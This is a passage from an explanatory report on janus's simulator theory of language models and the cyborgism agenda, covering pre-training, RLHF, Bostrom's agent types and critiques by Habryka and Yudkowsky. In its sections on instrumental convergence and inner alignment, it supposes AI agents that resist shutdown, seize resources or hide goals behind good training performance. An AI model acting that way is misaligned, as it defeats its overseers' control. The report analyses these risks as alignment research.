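# Simulator theory of language models and the cyborgism research agenda

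## What a language model is and how the two ideas arose

Simulator theory is an account of the nature of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It holds that a model trained only to predict text is a fixed rule for continuing text. The theory attributes goals to the characters in the text rather than to the rule, which can simulate an honest character or a swindler. The pseudonymous writer janus set out the theory in September 2022 in *Simulators*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong.

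Cyborgism, named after the February 2023 LessWrong post *Cyborgism*, is a proposal for using such models in AI safety research. A person sets all the goals and does all the steering, and the model generates text for the person to choose from instead of doing the research autonomously. Cyborgism therefore assumes that simulator theory is at least right that the model adds no goals of its own.

### Tokens, sampling and pre-training

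A language model works on text that software has split into tokens, such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, it gives "Paris" nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is", but spreads the probability over a dozen candidates after "My favourite colour is".

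The model only gives probabilities for the next token. To get a whole text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers call the drawing "sampling" and the resulting text a "rollout". Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to very different rollouts. Early draws affect everything after them, so a text that begins as a recipe will probably continue as one.

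The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers collect huge numbers of web pages, books and computer code, feed the model the beginning of a document, and compare its prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. It is zero if the model gave that token 100%, about 0.7 at 50%, and about 4.6 at 1%. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this over the whole collection. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that led to most of the developments in this report, has 175 billion parameters according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says it was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens.

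This procedure rewards a good deal of understanding, or something that serves the same purpose, but it doesn't reward truth or helpfulness. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest, a model must be able to carry out the multiplication. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, use the standard term "base model" for a model that has only been pre-trained.

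### One prompt, two continuations

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives a small example of how a base model behaves. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then with similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training and a close relative of the later ChatGPT, answered the same prompt by saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

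Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained the difference in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) by saying that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were "text on a random webpage". A bare line asking for an explanation to a six-year-old might well appear in a list of exercises, where another exercise would follow it. GPT-3's continuation was therefore a sensible prediction, but useless to anyone who wanted to hear about the moon.

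*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports similar cases. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Asked what a certain list does in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. The results vary because GPT-3 samples its output. The prompt could lead to either an exam paper or a helpful reply, and the first few tokens sampled determine which one GPT-3 writes.

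A user can also make a good answer more likely by writing a better prompt. If the prompt contains several questions, each followed by a good answer, the model is likely to continue the next question with a good answer too. This is called conditioning, which means narrowing the model's predictions by giving it evidence about what sort of text it is in. Marks and colleagues describe an early assistant that researchers made this way in 2021, by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's request. The underlying model was still only predicting a document, in this case a conversation with a helpful assistant.

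### Post-training

Post-training is the later training that makes helpful replies the default. For InstructGPT, OpenAI first hired people to write good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. Next, people ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, it trained GPT-3 further with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that receives high scores, using scores from the reward model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way, except that human trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022).

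The result is a chat model. The character who speaks in its replies is usually called the Assistant. This character is distinct from the model, which still computes probabilities for the next token of a conversation.

OpenAI's 2022 figures suggest that post-training noticeably changed GPT-3's output but took little computation. People preferred InstructGPT's output to that of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples, so good prompting closed less than half of the gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pre-training (one such unit is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second), 4.9 for the imitation stage and 60 for the reinforcement learning. Together, the two later stages used under 2% as much computation as pre-training.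 OpenAI suggested that so small an addition mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

That reading fits simulator theory because it implies that the helpful character was already available in the base model. But it concerns a 2022 model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that the company expects further growth. We therefore can't assume the 2% figure applies to current systems.

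### The older picture: an agent with a fixed goal

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, including systems far more capable than people. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose AI to study, and theorists reasoned about hypothetical machines. They worried most about agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing actions for their consequences.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, however pointless it looks to us. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with quite different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the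 most paperclips has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. It has a similar reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from giving it a different goal. A fixed goal and enough ability to plan are sufficient for this, without malice or a programming error in the usual sense. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nobody can count on the goal becoming more humane as the ability grows.

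Much of the discussion then concerned what kind of machine would be safest to build. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished four types, which an online reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15*, sets out with page references:

- Agent (Bostrom's own word is "sovereign"): acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range goals.
- Oracle: answers questions and does nothing else.
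- Genie: carries out a command, then waits for the next one.
- Tool: does a job for its user, as route-planning software does, without a design that makes it pursue goals.

Bostrom thought the boundaries between these types were not very firm. An oracle might turn out to be an agent that can act only by answering, and a genie differs only slightly from a sovereign. In his view, each type could more or less do the work of the others, so choosing a type meant choosing how to keep control of the machine.

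GPT-3 fits badly into this list. An oracle would have told the child about the moon landing, as would a genie ordered to explain it, but GPT-3 wrote more exercises. It also fits badly as a tool, because a tool has a job and GPT-3 will write a villain's monologue as readily as a tax form. janus rejected describing it as an agent whose goal is to predict text, for reasons that depend on how pre-training works, and proposed "simulator" as a fifth type.

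### From GPT-3 to the persona selection model

OpenAI's researchers presented GPT-3 in May 2020 mainly as a system that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. janus came across it that summer in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use the model. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus recalls spending hours a day there, and soon abandoning the game's format to let GPT-3 write long fictions and imaginary histories with only light editing. The histories kept turning into surrealism and horror, but the personalities in them stayed surprisingly coherent.

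janus credits this period with the ideas in *Simulators*. It was an unusual amount of direct observation, at a time when most published research tested language models on short questions with known answers. It was also one person's observation of texts which that person was shaping. janus says as much: the personalities survived partly because janus kept retrying or cutting the continuations that spoiled them. The same habit of generating many continuations and keeping the best later became the working method of cyborgism.

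*Simulators*, which is about base models, appeared in September 2022, when janus was working at Conjecture, an alignment start-up. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within weeks most people thought of a language model as a polite assistant that answers questions. This timing has complicated the theory's reception ever since. A reader who tries the moon-landing prompt on a chat model will get an explanation of the moon landing, and may not see why the theory attracted interest.

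The February 2023 post says at the start that "GPT" means base models, with a footnote for readers who know the name from ChatGPT. The post was partly a response to an OpenAI plan for automated assistants to take over more and more of alignment research under human supervision.

On 23 February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the persona selection model, which builds on the idea of simulated characters. According to this account, a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, or characters with stable traits, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to several earlier sources, including janus's 2022 essay. Their claim is more cautious than the slogan that a language model is a simulator. Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave, but much less sure that it is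 complete or that it will still hold as post-training grows.

### Why cyborgism needs simulator theory

The cyborgism agenda depends on simulator theory because *Cyborgism* defines a cyborg as a person and a model working together, with only the person's preferences directing the thinking. If a researcher works with an autonomous assistant, the assistant's preferences may also influence the result, and nobody can properly read the neural network that contains them. A simulator in janus's sense would have no such preferences. A researcher could read hundreds of its continuations and keep three, and only the researcher's aims would guide the selection.

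This also explains the preference for base models. The post claims that RLHF narrows the range of text a model can produce and makes the model more goal-directed. It offers little evidence for the second claim beyond inviting readers to spend time with both kinds of model and notice the difference. ChatGPT does behave more like one particular character, but simulator theory itself distinguishes a model from the characters it simulates, so a consistent character in the replies doesn't show that the underlying model has acquired goals.

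The case for cyborgism relies partly on simulator theory, but not the reverse. Simulator theory could be entirely correct and cyborgism still be a poor use of a researcher's time if base models produce too little worth selecting, and the cyborgism post describes most of its evidence as anecdotal. If simulator theory were wrong, and base models did have aims that showed in their predictions, a writer might still find it useful to pick among their continuations, but the argument that this is safer than delegating to an agent would lose its main premise.

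## How predicting the next token produces a simulation

During pre-training, a base model only predicts text that people have already written. It generates text afterwards, when a program runs it in a loop. Simulator theory is mainly about what that loop produces.

### The loop

Call the tokens of the text so far x₁, x₂, …, xₜ. In symbols, the model's probability for each candidate next token is:

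P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". The model's parameters stay the same throughout the loop, so only the text carries information from one step to the next. In *A note on 'semiotic physics'*, an explanation of janus's ideas, the pseudonymous writer metasemi compares the growing text to the tape of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that keeps its working memory on a strip of paper.

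The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, 18% of rollouts will begin with that exact sequence. The text can branch at every token, and metasemi describes the model as generating a "multiverse" of possible texts, with each rollout a single branch.

Participants in a seminar on janus's theory showed how earlier draws affect later ones by having a language model produce coin flips, choosing only between the tokens 0 and 1. Once the same digit had come up four or five times in a row, the model gave a high probability to that digit again, so long runs of zeros were far more likely than with a real coin. The first few zeros came up by chance, but they then became part of the text the model was continuing, and a text that starts with five zeros is likely to continue with more.

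### Why log-loss rewards honest probabilities

The log-loss is the pre-training penalty averaged over a text with N predictions:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The important property of this formula is that a model can't improve its average score by exaggerating. Suppose that in the training text "yes" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "no" follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is:

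−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.61 if q is 0.7, 0.76 if q is 0.9 and 1.39 if q is 0.99. The slope of the curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.7, where the penalty is lowest. With any number of tokens, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule.

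Log-loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, but some other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the developers instead gave the model a credit equal to the probability it had assigned to the right token. If the right token is "yes" 70% of the time and a single alternative the other 30%, a model that gives "yes" a probability of q earns an average credit of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Training would then push the model to give "yes" a probability of 1, and it would write "yes" every time. Log-loss preserves the alternative's 30% probability, which is why rollouts can have something like the variety of real writing.

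"Honest" here means faithful to the text. If people repeat a mistake more often than they correct it, an honest predictor gives the mistake a higher probability than the correction.

### The simulation objective and the laws of physics

janus calls the target of this training the "simulation objective": to match the rule by which the training text develops from one token to the next. The step from prediction to simulation follows from the multiplication above. If a model had every next-token probability right, it would also have the probability of every whole document right, because that is just the product. Running such a model in a loop would produce recipes, quarrels and court judgments as often as the source of the training text does, and no statistical test could tell the two apart.

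Real models fall short of this, and small errors add up over a long text. Suppose a model's log-loss is only 0.01 nats per token higher than the best possible. Over 1,000 tokens the gap is 10 nats, which means a typical real document is about 22,000 times as probable under the true distribution as under the model. Even if each sentence looked fine, someone who knew both distributions could still tell the model's writing from real text. The claim that rollouts become indistinguishable from training text is therefore a claim about the limit, and janus presents it as one.

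The objective also differs from producing convincing text. janus compares it with that of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network is trained to generate samples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In janus's example, a GAN for anime pictures always drew characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the GAN could leave them out because it generated its own samples. A language model in pre-training must predict whatever comes next in the document, including the difficult parts.

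The best-known part of the essay compares a base model to the laws of physics. These laws are the same everywhere, but they lead to different results from different starting conditions. They govern rocks as well as people, and they don't have the aims of the people they govern. In the same way, janus argues, a base model is a fixed rule, the prompt is a starting condition, and the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, develop according to the rule. A favourite illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although the rules that produce them don't move.

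janus uses the comparison to criticise how people tested GPT-3. If a student fails an exam, we don't conclude that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, since another student might pass under the same laws. Likewise, a wrong answer to one prompt shows that one particular text went badly. Another prompt might lead the same model to the right answer.

The comparison also covers learning. Physicists can't see the laws directly, so they watch how things move and look for rules that fit. If they had observed every possible situation, they could keep a table of what follows what, but a good theory is much more compact and also covers situations nobody has observed. Pre-training likewise starts from examples of how texts continue. The model has far too few parameters to store every possible text, so it reduces its loss by finding regularities, which let it continue prompts nobody has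 written before.

There are several places where the comparison breaks down, and janus and metasemi point out some of them:

- A page of text leaves out most of what caused it. Physical laws act on a complete physical state, but a base model has to continue a detective story without knowing whether the detective is married. janus calls such simulations "lazily rendered", meaning that details appear only when the text needs them.
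- The laws of physics are simple and the universe is enormous. With a language model it is the other way round, as metasemi notes: the text is short and the rule has billions of parameters. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, whereas much of what a simulated student knows must come from the model. janus accepts that the exam example can't be carried over without qualification.
- Many different rules could fit the same training text and then disagree about unusual prompts. Nothing in the objective itself determines which of them a model learns.

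metasemi also warns against taking the "physics" of a language model as an approximation to real physics. GPT-3 will continue a scene in which Harry Potter casts a spell as readily as one in which an engineer designs a bridge. It should, because people write both.

### How a prompt works as evidence

A prompt could come from several kinds of text, so the model's predictions have to account for each of them. Conditioning changes the weights of these possibilities according to Bayes' rule.

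Suppose that someone on a forum asks why their bread won't rise, and the prompt ends where the reply begins. On forums like this one, 30% of replies come from an expert and 70% from a joker. The reply then opens with a sensible sentence about the temperature of the water. An expert would write that sentence with probability 0.20 and a joker with probability 0.02. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The expert's share is now:

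(0.3 × 0.20) / (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.060 / 0.074 ≈ 0.81

A second sentence with the same two probabilities raises the probability of the expert to 0.98. The calculation is easier in odds. The odds of the expert start at 3 to 7, and each sentence multiplies them by ten, first to 30 to 7 and then to 300 to 7.

A good predictor has to account for this shift. The probability of such a sentence is 0.074 at the start, 0.17 after one has appeared, and nearly 0.20 after two. A model that stayed at 0.074 would have a higher log-loss, so pre-training pushes the model to behave as though it were updating its estimate of who is writing. The model doesn't need to contain a list of possible writers or do this calculation explicitly.

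If the user types both sentences, the rest of the reply will almost certainly read like an expert's. If the model samples them instead, some rollouts drift towards the expert and others towards the joker, but the expert's average share stays at 0.3. Given enough text, nearly every rollout settles on one or the other, and about three in ten settle on the expert. A better prompt will raise that proportion, but letting the reply run longer won't.

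This explains a trick that puzzled early users of GPT-3. janus quotes a user who had asked the model a question without success, then told it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and immediately got the correct answer. "This works, for some reason", the user wrote. On janus's account, GPT-3 was only continuing a text, as it did with the moon-landing prompt, and many texts on the internet follow a question with a bad answer. A correct answer is more likely to come next in a text where a brilliant machine replies. The new prompt made better use of abilities the model already had.

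That story is one anecdote, but janus also lists measured effects. Presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised GPT-3's accuracy by 400%, which fits the account well because a sorted list nearly always follows a sorting command in a Python session. Changing the order of the worked examples in a prompt raised scores on some benchmarks by up to 30%, which is harder to fit to the account. Reordering the examples barely changes the evidence about who is writing, so it should barely change an ideal predictor's output. GPT-3's sensitivity to the order suggests that it only roughly followed Bayes' rule when updating on its prompts.

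A prompt can't add an ability the model lacks. And most existing text about brilliant machines is science fiction by ordinary human authors, so a prompt that introduces a superhuman answer may produce more science fiction. janus lists as an open question what powerful models do under such unusual conditions.

### Habryka's review

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed the essay after the release of GPT-4 and called its core thesis wrong. Habryka defines a simulator as something that predicts a system's later state by repeatedly applying a rule for how the system gets from one moment to the next. Habryka sees no reason to think that a language model predicts its next token this way.

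The main example involves hash functions, which turn an input, such as a password, into a scrambled code. Computing the code is easy, but recovering the input from it is meant to be practically impossible. In the example, a web page lists a code followed by its input. The person who made the page started with the input, computed the code, and pasted the two in reverse order. To predict the input from the code, a model would have to crack the hash. Modeling what the person did next wouldn't help, because they only pasted something they already had.

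This is a good argument about what log-loss rewards, but it is weaker evidence about how GPT-4 worked, because GPT-4 couldn't crack a well-designed hash by any method. It would presumably write a plausible input instead, as one would expect if it had learned how such pages look. Habryka's other cases, hard arithmetic and obscure geography questions, are better evidence because models often get those right. The models probably do so by solving the problem, without first simulating a person who solves it.

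Habryka also points out that even people mostly imitate others without simulating them in this sense. An actor in a historical film thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be difficult, and may use modern knowledge to solve a problem before working out how the character could have solved it. A language model differs from a person at least as much as an actor differs from a role, so there is little reason to expect its internal processes to resemble those of the people it imitates.

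Another objection is that language models have more knowledge than any living person, so no real process apart from another language model would write such text. Habryka raised this in reply to a commenter sympathetic to the essay, who had suggested a rule of thumb for base models, which was to work out what real process most probably produced the text so far and predict what that process would write next. The commenter limited the claim to base models and defended it with an example. It is hard to get a base model to write a rap about the benefits of blood donation that is also careful with the evidence, because few people write such things. The usual solution is a prompt that makes it believable that someone with both skills is writing. The model may have more knowledge than anyone, but the knowledge that appears in a given text still depends on who seems to be writing it.

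Habryka's strongest complaint may be about the essay's influence. Habryka had seen people conclude from it that base models can't be at all aware of their own situation, that language models can't become better than humans at a task, and that making them larger is safe because it only makes the simulation more accurate. None of these conclusions follows from the mathematics of log-loss, and Habryka notes that models have already surpassed people at some tasks.

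Others have stated the strong reading that Habryka criticises. LessWrong's community-written entry, *Simulator Theory*, said that models trained on a large body of text simulate "the mechanics underlying our world". Habryka cited that wording, and the sympathetic commenter agreed that it went too far. The entry later referred instead to the mechanics of the process that generated the text, which might mean the people writing or the events they describe. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), a position paper from the University of Amsterdam, proposes a "simulator hypothesis" that a text predictor optimised strongly enough will simulate the causal processes that created the text. It adds that a model may need to simulate the speakers' thoughts to predict a conversation. Habryka's arguments apply directly to this version, and the paper offers no experiment to support it.

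### Yudkowsky's objection

Habryka thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, had already identified the essay's central mistake. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write that list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. To predict it from left to right, a model has to factorise the product, which is extremely hard for large numbers.

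Ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to produce. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which possibly nobody could have predicted. A person may spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Anyone can make up nonsense such as "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but a predictor would have to know the speaker extremely well to give "mongo" a 20% probability in advance.

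Yudkowsky then argues that predicting human errors, as a model in pre-training has to do, isn't the same as being prone to them. An actress who knows you well enough could play you and make exactly the mistakes you would make, without being as error-prone as you. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and different from it, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

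Experiments support the claim that predicting and writing are separate skills. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports two experiments that compared people with language models on web text. One measured how often the first guess was right, and the other measured perplexity, which converts log-loss into the effective number of equally likely options the predictor is choosing among. People did worse than fairly small models in both, even though such models write much less well than the people they beat.

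The argument refutes the idea that a model trained on human text must stop improving at human level, but janus never held that idea. Janus's essay describes something that can predict everything as "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts". Commenters on Yudkowsky's post also objected that its title makes a claim about what the models are, while the arguments concern only what the training task demands. One questioned whether "harder than being a human" means anything, since perfectly predicting the signals from your own eyes would also be a task of unlimited difficulty. Yudkowsky answered that he was claiming only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve the model's task. His claim is true and compatible with nearly everything in janus's essay.

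### Where the simulation takes place

Most replies to Habryka made the point that the essay is about the text and hardly covers the inside of the network. Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward. Davis thought janus might have done better to choose another word, but that the important discovery didn't depend on the name. In 2014 nobody expected that developers could copy so much intelligence from data by training a model to predict it, and the result fitted none of Bostrom's types.

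Charlie Steiner, another contributor to the forum, distinguished a correct reading of "GPT is a simulator" from a mistaken one. In the correct reading, sampling from the model simulates a world made of text, and the model supplies the rule for getting from one state of the text to the next. The mistaken reading is that the model contains a representation of the physical Earth, moves it slightly forward in time, and reads off the next word.

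Joe Collman made the same division. Adding one token is a single step of the simulation, and a long string of tokens is the simulation itself. The process inside the network that selects the token is very unlikely to be a simulation. One commenter proposed the terms "behavioural simulator", for something that imitates the output of a process, and "procedural simulator", for something that also imitates its workings. Traditional weather forecasting programs are procedural simulators, because they divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate the physics of each. Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a behavioural simulator, because it learned from past weather how weather tends to develop and makes forecasts without doing those calculations.

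janus endorsed the modest reading. In a later review of the essay, janus wrote that it mostly makes obvious and uncontroversial points, and that people who find controversial claims in it have usually misread it. That is fair as far as the definitions go, but the essay invited the misreading. One reader counted 47 uses of the word "physics", of which only the first few make clear that it is a metaphor, and janus writes at length about virtual realities and simulated minds.

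In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Greenblatt (2023) recommends giving up the word "simulator". Greenblatt argues that what janus calls a simulation doesn't correspond to a single simulation of reality, and that it is better to ask directly what the model would predict for the next token. Evan Hubinger replied that his own team had written about "predictors" for similar reasons.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that calling an AI a "predictor" confuses different levels of description. At the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, he writes, a human is a next-sensation predictor, and this tells us little about how either one thinks. "Predictor" describes the task the network was trained on and "simulator" describes what comes out when a program runs it in a loop, but neither word describes the computation in between.

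### What the framing predicts

If simulator theory makes no claim about the network's internal workings, it may seem to add nothing to the statement that the model predicts text. Habryka made this objection using AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero also steps a game forward, move by move, when choosing what to play. If any system that updates a state counts as a simulator, AlphaZero is one too, and calling a language model a simulator gives us no particular expectations about it.

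Steiner answered that the two systems would continue the same game differently. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, AlphaZero will look for the strongest move rather than play like Carlsen, because its training rewarded winning and removed any tendency to play differently depending on whose game it was continuing. A model trained to predict game records should instead continue in Carlsen's style, and after 20 moves by a beginner it should start to blunder, even if it could find better moves.

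This prediction covers much more than chess. A base model's skill should vary with the apparent skill of the writer. It should continue careless code with more careless code, and we should learn little from one failure about what it could do with another prompt. Someone who saw the model as an oracle would expect its best answer every time, and someone who saw it as an agent would expect the same aims to appear in every text. The results with GPT-3 fit Steiner's expectation better than either.

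All of this also follows from next-token prediction, if one thinks carefully about what the training text contains. Steiner concedes that the simulator framing is no more accurate than reasoning from next-token prediction, but it sums up several steps of that reasoning in one word, which makes some consequences easier to notice. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had used GPT models heavily for years, reported this benefit. Before the essay, nostalgebraist had to construct a separate argument against each misleading statement about GPT, but afterwards could answer them all with a single remark.

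Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained that people explain a model's output by saying that it was simulating someone who would say that. Such an explanation fits any output after the fact. The simulation framing is informative only when someone uses it to predict from the prompt what sort of text will follow, as in the chess example.

Even then, the theory is little help when the difficulty lies in the computation. It doesn't let us predict which sums a model will get right, and it wouldn't have led anyone to expect a failure that Turner mentions, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. Collman preferred the more cautious claim that GPT "currently produces simulations", because past behaviour can't guarantee that a network will keep following the patterns of its training text when it is larger or in an unfamiliar situation. The theory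 describes what a model does if it has learned only to predict, and whether a given model has learned only that depends on its internals.

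## Simulated characters, their goals and the argument about risk

A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in a rollout, such as a detective in a story, an expert on a forum, or something without a mind, like a storm. The simulator is the model that generates these simulacra. janus's argument about risk depends on this distinction, because a character can have a goal that the model lacks.

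Simulacra appear and disappear as the text unfolds, while the model stays the same. The same model can write two characters with opposite aims in one scene, and it will make one of them fail if the plot requires it. janus saw no sign that GPT-3 favoured any character's success or survival.

The same laws of physics govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so knowledge of the course belongs to the students and not to the laws. Likewise, "Does GPT-3 know this?" has no single answer if one prompt leads to a correct reply and another to a wrong one. "Is GPT-3 an agent?" is also ambiguous, because "GPT-3" could mean the network or a character in the text.

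Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate their view of simulated characters with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the person regenerates the last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of characters, because the text at any moment is compatible with many of them and each new sentence rules some out. They note that the problem is easy to fix in the game by having the chatbot write down its object in a hidden monologue.

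### Why the older categories fit badly

janus compared GPT-3 with Bostrom's four types and with behaviour cloning, a machine-learning method that copies a skill from recordings of someone performing it. GPT-3 can behave like any of these in a suitable text, but janus thought that none of them described the model itself.

The argument against calling GPT an "agent" is the most important for safety. The writer Gwern had said that people who use GPT for long enough begin to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus replied that there is no evidence of an agent behind the roles. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reasons to make text more predictable, to improve itself and to stop people from switching it off, and janus would have been very surprised to see GPT do any of this. The training text can't be summarised by a single goal either, because its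 writers wanted incompatible things and were often bad at getting them, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't part of anyone's plan.

GPT-3's good behaviour is weak evidence here, since it had little opportunity to resist anything. Most of the support for janus's view has to come from how pre-training works. The other categories fail for simpler reasons:

- Oracle: an oracle tries to give true answers, but pre-training rewards realistic text, including realistic mistakes. janus adds that researchers who think of GPT as an oracle tend to ask for the final answer at once, when it might do better with room to work through the problem.
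- Genie: InstructGPT follows commands, but following commands is only one of the many patterns in human writing.
- Tool: developers build a tool for a particular job, and nobody trained GPT-3 for the jobs people found for it.
- Behaviour cloning: this is literally what pre-training does, but the name suggests a copy of one person who sets the limit on the copy's skill. GPT-3 can continue situations that nobody has written about. janus also cites the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learned from random play and then performed far better than the play it had learned from.

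### The prediction orthogonality thesis

janus's prediction orthogonality thesis says that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal. These agents can be as incompetent as you like, but no more competent than the model's own ability allows. The thesis follows from Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals vary independently, together with the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. A better predictor can still predict a fool, just as a good novelist can write one.

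The thesis implies that a model's loss can fall without anything becoming more agentic. As a model gets better at predicting a text about an indecisive person, it portrays the indecision more convincingly. However, the thesis only covers what a model can simulate, not how often a cruel or power-hungry character appears, which depends on the training text and the prompt.

The thesis also assumes that the model is aimed at prediction. A network might predict well in training while pursuing something else, as an employee might work hard only to get promoted. Researchers use "inner alignment" to mean a match between the goal training rewards and the goal a network acquires. janus states this assumption in a footnote and warns that the thesis may fail without it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider the thesis "basically right" but examine the assumption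 at length.

### Why predictive training doesn't reward power-seeking

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to systems that choose actions for their consequences. A program that learns a game by reinforcement learning is such a system, because training reinforces an early move that leads to a win forty moves later. Training can reinforce gathering resources for the same reason.

Pre-training has no counterpart to this. It scores each prediction immediately against the next token of an existing document, then gives the model the real token regardless of what it predicted. The model never adds to the text, so it can't affect what it has to predict next.

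For example, suppose half of all documents begin with A and half with B. After A the next token is always the same, but after B there are ten equally likely ones. An accurate model gives A and B 50% each. Its average penalty is 0.69 for the first token and 1.15 for the second, or 1.84 in total. Now suppose the model gives A 90% because documents that begin with A are easier to predict. The first penalty rises to 1.20, while the second remains 1.15 because half the documents still begin with B. The total is now 2.36, so training will push the model back towards 50%.

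If the model instead wrote the first token itself and training scored only the second, it could always write A and reduce its penalty to zero. Training would then reward it for steering. The anime GAN that avoided drawing hands could steer in a similar way because it generated its own samples.

janus calls the scoring in pre-training "deontological", after the ethical theories that judge an act by itself rather than by its results. The argument shows that pre-training gives a model no reward for gaining influence. It doesn't show that a network can't acquire such a tendency in some other way. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, which does score text that the model has written.

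### Preparing for later tokens

janus acknowledged in 2022 that pre-training isn't quite as short-sighted as this account suggests. GPT is a transformer, a type of network that computes intermediate results at every token and lets later positions look them up through a mechanism called attention. When the model predicts the fiftieth token badly, training also adjusts the calculations it did at the tenth. It therefore rewards the model for preparing material that will be useful later.

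*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations of such preparation. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it is useless for the current one. In "breadcrumbs", the calculations that are best for the current token also happen to help with later ones. The researchers trained models without letting errors at later tokens adjust earlier calculations, and compared them with normally trained models. They found clear evidence of pre-caching in artificial data constructed for the test. This shows that training can produce pre-caching, but not how much of it occurs with ordinary text.

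In *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), janus gave up the claim that pre-training is short-sighted in general and defended a narrower one, that it is "consequence-blind". A model's computation at the tenth token may help it predict the fiftieth, but it can't change what the fiftieth will be. The narrower claim is enough for the argument about power. In the example above, pre-caching could help a model prepare for B but wouldn't make B rarer. janus adds that the claim no longer holds when developers train models on AI-generated text, because a model's output can then influence later training data.

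### Self-fulfilling predictions

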